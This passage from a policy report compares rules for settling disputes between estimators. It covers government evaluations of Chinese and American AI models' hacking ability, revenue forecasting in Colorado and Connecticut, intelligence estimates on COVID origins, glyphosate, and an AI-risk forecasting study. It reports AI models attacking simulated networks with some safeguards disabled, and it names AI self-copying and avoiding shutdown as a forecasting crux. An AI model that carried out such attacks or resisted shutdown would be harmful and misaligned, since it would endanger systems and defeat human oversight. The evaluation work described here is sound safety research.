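| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Only a few | 79% | 63% | Not given | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |

V4 scored within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six tests, all public, and 33 to 39 points lower on the other three, two of which are not public.

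One explanation is contamination, meaning that a model saw the public questions in training. The two software tests seem to support this, since V4 scored 74% on the public one and only 44% on the private one, while GPT-5.5 scored 81% and 78%. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored 73% and 41%. V4 scores close to that model on almost every test, with a small advantage in mathematics. If contamination explains V4's lower private score, it probably explains GPT-5.4 mini's too.

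Another possibility is that the public tests have become too easy to separate good models from better ones. If V4 solves 90% of the tasks on a test, a model with 12.5 times the odds solves about 99%, so a large difference in ability appears as a gap of nine percentage points. This could explain the mathematics results, but not the FrontierScience results, where both models had plenty of room to improve.

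The gap also varies with the kind of task. In late 2025, CAISI tested an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. It scored 93% on the SMT mathematics test, and GPT-5 scored 92%. On Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, it scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%. CTF-Archive-Diamond is also public, although CAISI compiled it and estimated V4's score from only a subset of its tasks. Chinese models may be weaker at long practical tasks than at exam questions, whether or not the test is public.

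The results can also be read more suspiciously, because an American government office found the largest gaps partly on tests that DeepSeek can't run. CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, has an interest in the result. NIST's announcement of CAISI's 2025 evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models included a promise that the department would "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI". Outsiders can't inspect PortBench for faults or for tasks that happen to suit American models. Still, PortBench is only one of the nine tests, and a separate organization, the ARC Prize Foundation, holds the ARC-AGI-2 questions. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result to check that it was running the model properly, and it reported that V4 was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests.

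CAISI's main defence is that it committed to its set of tests in advance, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report. The advance commitment means CAISI couldn't have picked tests after seeing V4's scores, but it doesn't show that the set was balanced, and CAISI already had a good idea from the Kimi K2 evaluation of where Chinese models were weak.

The size of the gap also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI gives five domains equal weight, so the single test of abstract reasoning counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. With these weights, V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 14 if all nine tests had counted equally. Neither weighting is wrong, but someone worried about cyberattacks would want different weights from someone choosing a mathematics tutor.

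CAISI has since changed its tests. In July, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined another Chinese open model without an abstract reasoning test and with a new cyber test. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The change of tests may explain some of the narrowing of the gap from eight months to six. CAISI also used a prompt supplied by the developer, Z.ai, for the mathematics tests, and reported that scores were 5–10% lower without it, a larger difference than V4's whole deficit in mathematics.

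Even an agreed estimate of the lag might not answer the question officials care about. On 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* that anyone considering a slowdown by American companies needs to know what the gap would be afterwards. Chinese developers get some of their capability from American models, for example through distillation (training a model on another model's answers). If they rely heavily on American models, a slowdown in the United States would also slow them.

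### Two institutes, one assessment

The argument started again on 16 July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*, from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual view that Chinese models trail American ones by six to eight months.

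A week after Kimi K3's release, the British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint study of its hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The study used two main tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that a model has to break through in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the American average on ExploitBench.

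| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws for which it gained the power to run any code | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, and the testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

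These results don't contradict Moonshot's, because a model can be near the frontier in general and well behind in writing exploits. The institutes' results are also preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and their overall cyber score for it came from ExploitBench alone. Details of the set-up can shift such scores. In CAISI's report earlier in July, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, three points lower than in the joint assessment.

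The joint assessment counts as one estimate, even though two institutes issued it. They published a single set of results, so readers can't tell whether both ran the tests or they divided the work. Having two governments' names on it does make the result harder to dismiss as American self-promotion.

The institutes' separate work on GLM-5.2 comes closer to providing two independent estimates. CAISI judged the model's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Later in July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reached the same conclusion from 70 short tasks of its own. On UK AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, nearly seven months older. UK AISI put V4 about five months behind on the short tasks and further behind on the networks. It acknowledged that it had probably underestimated open models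 slightly because it had not tuned its methods to them. UK AISI could have read CAISI's report first, so the agreement isn't fully independent, but the two institutes used different tasks. UK AISI also planned to test Kimi K3 again this way once Moonshot had released the parameters, which would provide a second estimate.

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report also helps explain the pause in its publications that officials ordered in June. CAISI published that report alone, so the joint assessment was not a one-time exception for a foreign partner. Both July reports were about Chinese models, which fits the theory that officials had restricted reports by subject.

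### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Estimators also disagreed about how far ahead the best American model was. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models". A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that security specialists had become calmer. Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests and that its release had not led to disaster.

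Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that people were often arguing about different things. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April was clearly better, but several older tests were too easy to show the difference.

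The critics and defenders also confused finding a flaw in software with writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit writing. On this combined measure, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

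However, a model is less far ahead of trend if the trend is faster than previously thought, and estimates of the trend were changing quickly. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. In May, 21 organizations recorded about 3.6 times as many serious flaws as their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to search for them. If the number of flaws found rises in proportion to effort, searching four times as hard with an older model could have produced the same increase. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already searched.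 Epoch concluded that the gain in finding flaws was unclear, and that the model's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

Epoch did this with results that UK AISI, developers and academics had already published. It could clear up much of the argument without testing the model itself, which is encouraging for a legislative office with no laboratory. But it couldn't run the experiment that would probably have settled the question, which was to give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget and code and count what each one found. Only someone with access to Mythos Preview could do that.

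Two weeks later, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the dispute hardly mattered because open models were advancing so fast. Kimi K3's results in July gave that view mixed support. An open model could now sometimes break through a small, weakly defended network by itself, but K3 produced no exploits of the most serious kind in 41 tries.

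## How disagreements between estimators are settled

Epoch AI cleared up much of the argument over Mythos Preview, but nobody had to accept its conclusions. A government with several estimators needs a rule for when they still disagree. Some American states make their forecasters agree on one number. Colorado lets legislators choose a forecast, and Connecticut gives one official the deciding vote. Intelligence agencies include the disagreement in their reports. Other disputes call for checking whether the estimators are answering the same question, or for having them work on the problem together.

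### Colorado's legislators pick a forecast

Colorado's governor and legislature each have their own economists, who present competing revenue forecasts every quarter. The six legislators on the Joint Budget Committee, which drafts the state budget, choose which forecast to use when they balance it, as the Tax Policy Center explains.

In March 2026 the governor's office expected $481.5 million more revenue in the fiscal year ending that June than the legislature's economists did. The gap was less than 3% of revenue, and most of it came from different expectations about tax filings, according to KUNC's *State shortfall tops $1.5 billion as uncertainty casts shadow* (2026). But it greatly changed how far the state would fall short of the reserve the governor wanted, which was 13% of spending. The state would miss that target by $527 million on the legislature's forecast, but by only $53 million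 on the governor's.

The committee's staff recommended neither forecast. Harper (2026), in *General Fund Overview Under March 2026 Forecasts*, explained the consequences of each kind of mistake. A forecast that was too low would lead the committee to cut services unnecessarily, while one that was too high might force it to make cuts halfway through the budget year, when they do more damage. To save half of a programme's annual budget in January, for example, the state would have to stop funding it for the rest of the year.

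The committee chose the governor's higher forecast, and by June the choice looked sound. The legislature's economists had raised their forecast by $489 million to $17.01 billion (Castle Rock Chamber of Commerce, *June 2026 Quarterly Revenue Forecast*), almost exactly what the governor's office had predicted in March. Legislative Council Staff (2026) expected the state to end the year with $116 million more in reserve than the law required, partly because legislators had lowered the requirement from its usual 15%.

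One good choice doesn't show that the rule works well. Legislators facing painful cuts will usually be tempted to choose the higher forecast. Suppose each forecast is typically off by 3% and the two errors correlate at 0.8. A committee that always chose the higher one would overestimate revenue by about 0.8% on average, or $130 million in a state that collects $17 billion. Always siding with the governor would not have the same effect, because the governor's forecast is sometimes the lower one. In September 2025, the governor forecast $17.0 billion and the legislature forecast $17.17 billion, according to Capitol Releases.

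The choice also covers only revenue. In September 2026, state economists warned of a shortfall of nearly $1.6 billion in the next budget. The governor's budget director blamed most of it on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado Looking at $1.6 Billion Budget Deficit Next Year* (2026).

Harper's two kinds of mistake point to another weakness: the public sees only the number a legislator chose, not the reason for choosing it. A legislator might choose the lower forecast because it seems more likely, which is a prediction, or because sudden cuts seem worse than unnecessary ones, which is a value judgement. A committee that wanted to be careful could instead use the forecast it believed and hold a larger reserve, which would show how cautious it was being. Raising the reserve from 13% to 15% would have cost about $340 million.

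### Connecticut's tie-breaker

In Connecticut, the governor's budget secretary and the head of the legislature's fiscal office must agree on a revenue estimate by 10 November each year. If they can't, each publishes a separate estimate, and the state comptroller must issue the official one by 20 November, according to Justia's *2012 Connecticut General Statutes* (2012). The comptroller can adopt either estimate or any figure between them, according to the State of Connecticut's *Consensus Revenue*. Voters elect the comptroller separately, so the comptroller works for neither office, but may belong to the governor's party.

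It is unclear how often comptrollers have used this tie-breaking power. The threat of it may matter more than its use, because an office that refuses to compromise loses control of the result within ten days. Connecticut adopted its system after a dispute that lasted weeks in 2009, and such disputes had stopped by 2014. But the requirement to agree may have helped as much as the tie-breaker.

The two offices can still confuse the public by projecting different deficits, because the law makes them agree on revenue but not on spending. In October 2016 the legislature's office projected a deficit of $77.9 million for the fiscal year, while the governor's office projected one of about $5 million. Gaffney Bennett's *The Capitol Beat* (2016) reported that someone at a Rotary lunch asked the comptroller, Kevin Lembo, why the figures differed.

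Letting the comptroller choose a figure between the two estimates can reward exaggeration, as averaging estimates does in a consensus group. If the comptroller had to choose one of the two, an exaggerated estimate would probably lose. Arbitrators in American baseball settle some salary disputes this way. The disadvantage is that the official figure can't be a compromise, even when the truth probably lies between the two.

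An independent expert to settle disagreements over AI estimates would be harder to find, because someone who can judge two laboratories' tests of a new model has quite likely worked for one of them or for the developer.

### Printing the dissent

American intelligence agencies don't have to agree before they issue a joint estimate. The law requires the Director of National Intelligence to make sure policymakers know when analysts disagree. A national intelligence estimate therefore gives the main view and any dissent, and the classified version usually names the dissenting agency.

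The agencies also have rules for expressing uncertainty. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Analysts state their confidence separately, because it describes the quality of their evidence. High confidence generally means good information from several sources, and low confidence means fragmentary or poorly corroborated information, or questionable sources. An analyst could have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but low confidence in an estimate that a coup is 80% likely.

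The agencies' work on the origins of COVID-19 shows how this works over several years. In May 2021 President Biden gave them 90 days to judge whether the virus had reached people from an infected animal or through a laboratory accident. They published their main conclusions on 27 August and a longer version on 29 October, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases declassified COVID-19 assessment*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that four agencies favoured a natural origin, one favoured a laboratory, and three could not decide. Two of the undecided agencies later changed their positions.

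| | August 2021 | June 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Natural, low confidence | Natural, low confidence | Natural |
| FBI | Laboratory, moderate confidence | Laboratory, moderate confidence | Laboratory |
| Energy Department | Undecided | Laboratory, low confidence | Laboratory |
| CIA | Undecided | Undecided | Laboratory, low confidence |
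| One other unnamed agency | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The CIA had no new evidence when it judged in January 2025 that Covid was more likely to have leaked from a laboratory. It had reanalysed what it already knew about the virus, its spread and conditions in Chinese laboratories, and it still considered both a laboratory and a natural origin plausible. A US official said in Dawn's *CIA says Covid ‘more likely’ to have leaked from lab* that the previous director, William Burns, had ordered the review and that the CIA finished it before John Ratcliffe took over. The timing still invited suspicion, because Ratcliffe had just arrived and had long argued for a laboratory leak.

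Politicians presented the disagreement as more settled than it was. Fortune (2025) reported that Tom Cotton, the Republican who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, welcomed the CIA's judgement as a finding that a leak was "the most plausible explanation". In April 2025 the White House published a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID. In January, intelligence officials had considered the question open enough to plan a panel of outside experts, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*.

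In June 2026, after Congress ordered a declassification review, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard released more files on COVID's origins. Her office's announcement, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, treated a lab leak as fact and accused "politicized career leadership" of helping to suppress it. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* reports that one of the files, a 2020 assessment, found the Wuhan laboratory capable of work that could lead to such a leak, but did not find that a leak had happened. South Asian Herald's *Gabbard releases declassified COVID origin files reigniting lab leak debate* notes that the agencies did not issue a new joint judgement with the files.

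Publishing the dissents worked better here than it did for Iraq in 2002, when the public version left out the most important one. Readers in 2021 could see that the agencies were divided and that most had weak evidence. But publishing the dissents couldn't resolve the dispute, because the evidence that might resolve it is probably in China.

Readers who counted how many agencies favoured each origin also learned less than they thought. The FBI and the Energy Department favoured a laboratory origin for different reasons. A count would also group an agency that put the chance of a laboratory origin at 60% with one that put it at 95%, rather than with one that put it at 45%. If the agencies had published probabilities, readers could have seen which of them were close.

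### Two questions about a weedkiller

Some estimators disagree because they answer different questions. Glyphosate, the weedkiller long sold as Roundup, is the usual example. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016 a joint panel of the WHO and the UN's food agency concluded that glyphosate in people's diets was unlikely to cause cancer.

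The two WHO findings are compatible because IARC judges hazard, which is whether something can cause cancer, while the joint panel judged risk, which also depends on how much of it people consume. IARC's categories reflect the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the danger, which is why processed meat is in the same category as tobacco.

This explanation fits the regulators less well. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has consistently found that glyphosate does not cause cancer, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026). The European Food Safety Authority considered exposure too, but in November 2015 it also found glyphosate unlikely to be a cancer hazard. The European Chemicals Agency, judging only hazard, declined to classify it as a carcinogen in 2017. The agencies answered IARC's own question differently, partly because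 they used different evidence. IARC relied on public studies and included research on commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients. The regulators also used manufacturers' unpublished studies and concentrated on glyphosate itself.

Governments and courts made decisions while the scientific dispute continued. The EU renewed its approval of glyphosate for ten years in 2023. In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that the EPA had not properly supported its conclusion about cancer. The agency withdrew the decision containing that conclusion but did not change its view. In February 2026, President Trump ordered the agriculture secretary to encourage the production and use of glyphosate.

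On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that people can't sue under state law over a missing cancer warning if the EPA approved the label without one (Hjelmaas (2026), *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The court decided whose judgement controls the label, but not whether that judgement is correct. Experts told OPB that the ruling could greatly reduce the exposure of Roundup's manufacturer in tens of thousands of cases (*U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability*, 2026).

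AI estimators can appear to disagree when they are answering different questions, such as what a model can do and how much harm it is likely to cause.

### When the rivals work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree try to find out why, often with a neutral moderator, and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. Of the 22 participants, 11 were sceptics, made up of nine superforecasters and two specialists. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, many of them recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy.

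The two groups, one sceptical and one concerned, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization by 2100. They spent eight weeks reading, debating online and holding moderated video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
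| Catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Even the small convergence in estimates of catastrophe had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI risk.

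Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. Both expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different views about evidence. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of humans had driven many less intelligent species extinct.

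Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The gap would narrow so little partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. A 10% chance of a 1% risk already comes to 0.1%.

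The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how experts in general would respond. But the Forecasting Research Institute's larger exercise in 2022 had a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters debated for four months without materially changing each other's views. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the questions that had answers by mid-2025, so scoring the forecasts didn't identify a winner either.

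Adversarial collaborations in other fields have done somewhat better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had taken part in them. About 34% of responses described someone changing their beliefs, 24% described no change, and 41% described the outcome as complicated. Scientists in a dispute can often run an experiment together, but nobody can run one on an event in 2100.

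Forecasters may change their minds more in response to events than to debate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, first in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. Among those who answered both times, superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06, roughly halving the gap. This is agreement about the size of AI's impact, not the chance of catastrophe.

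### Matching the rule to the dispute

The working paper *Why They Disagree* sorts the premises behind podcast debates about AI into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A government choosing a rule for settling disagreements probably needs to distinguish only three kinds of dispute.

| Kind of dispute | Example | Rule most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement: what can the model do now? | How far does DeepSeek's V4 trail American models? | Check that the estimators are asking the same question, then have them run a few tests together |
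| Forecast: what will happen? | When will a model that can attack a hospital network be free to download? | Publish each estimator's probability and score it later |
| Value: what should the public accept? | Is preventing a possible attack worth delaying a useful model by a month? | Let elected officials choose and give their reasons |

Adversarial collaboration should work best on measurement disputes, because the rivals can agree on the number of attempts, the tools and the passing score before they test the model. It can still help with disputes over forecasts by showing which tests would change the rivals' minds. The sceptics in the 2023 study said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory, so estimators have good reason to look for such abilities.

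When forecasts differ, a government sometimes still needs one official number, for example to set a budget for protecting hospitals. The estimators can try to agree on one, and if they fail, a tie-breaker can choose a number, but only within the range between their figures. A tie-breaker would be a poor way to settle a dispute about the chance of a catastrophe, because an official figure would hide how little anyone knows.

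Letting politicians choose between forecasts, as Colorado does, is riskier than letting them make value judgements. They may know no better than the forecasters which forecast is right, and they have a reason to prefer the convenient one. It is better to ask officials which mistake they would rather risk.

Most disputes involve all three kinds of disagreement, so it helps to take them in order. If two estimators disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release, they can first compare test results, then their assumptions about attackers. Any disagreement that remains may be about how much danger is acceptable.

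### Acting before anyone knows who is right

Governments often have to decide before a dispute is settled, but sometimes the dispute doesn't affect the decision. A government can improve laboratory safety and monitor wildlife markets without knowing whether the pandemic started in a laboratory or a market. One sceptic in the 2023 study saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity and a 25% chance, since both were far too high.

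When the answer matters, officials can calculate how sure they need to be. In an invented example, delaying a model for a month would cost $200 million, and a major attack would cost $10 billion. Estimator A puts the chance that the delay would prevent such an attack at 1%, and Estimator B puts it at 10%.

1. The delay pays for itself if its chance of preventing the attack is above 2%, because 2% of $10 billion is $200 million.
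2. If A is right, the delay prevents $100 million of expected damage, so it wastes $100 million overall.
3. If B is right, the delay prevents $1 billion of expected damage, so refusing to delay loses $800 million overall.
4. The delay is therefore worthwhile if officials think there is more than about an 11% chance that B is right.

Officials only have to decide whether B has a reasonable chance of being right, not which estimator to believe. But this method rewards exaggeration. If B claimed a 50% chance of preventing the attack, officials would need only a 2% chance that B was right. They should trust B less as its claims become more extreme, unless its past forecasts or its evidence justify them.

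Governments can also limit the harm from a wrong decision by making it temporary. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days in June 2026, but it hadn't disclosed the order, so outsiders couldn't tell what evidence would have ended it sooner. A public order could list the test results that would justify lifting it early, and expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it. The estimators could run those tests in the meantime.
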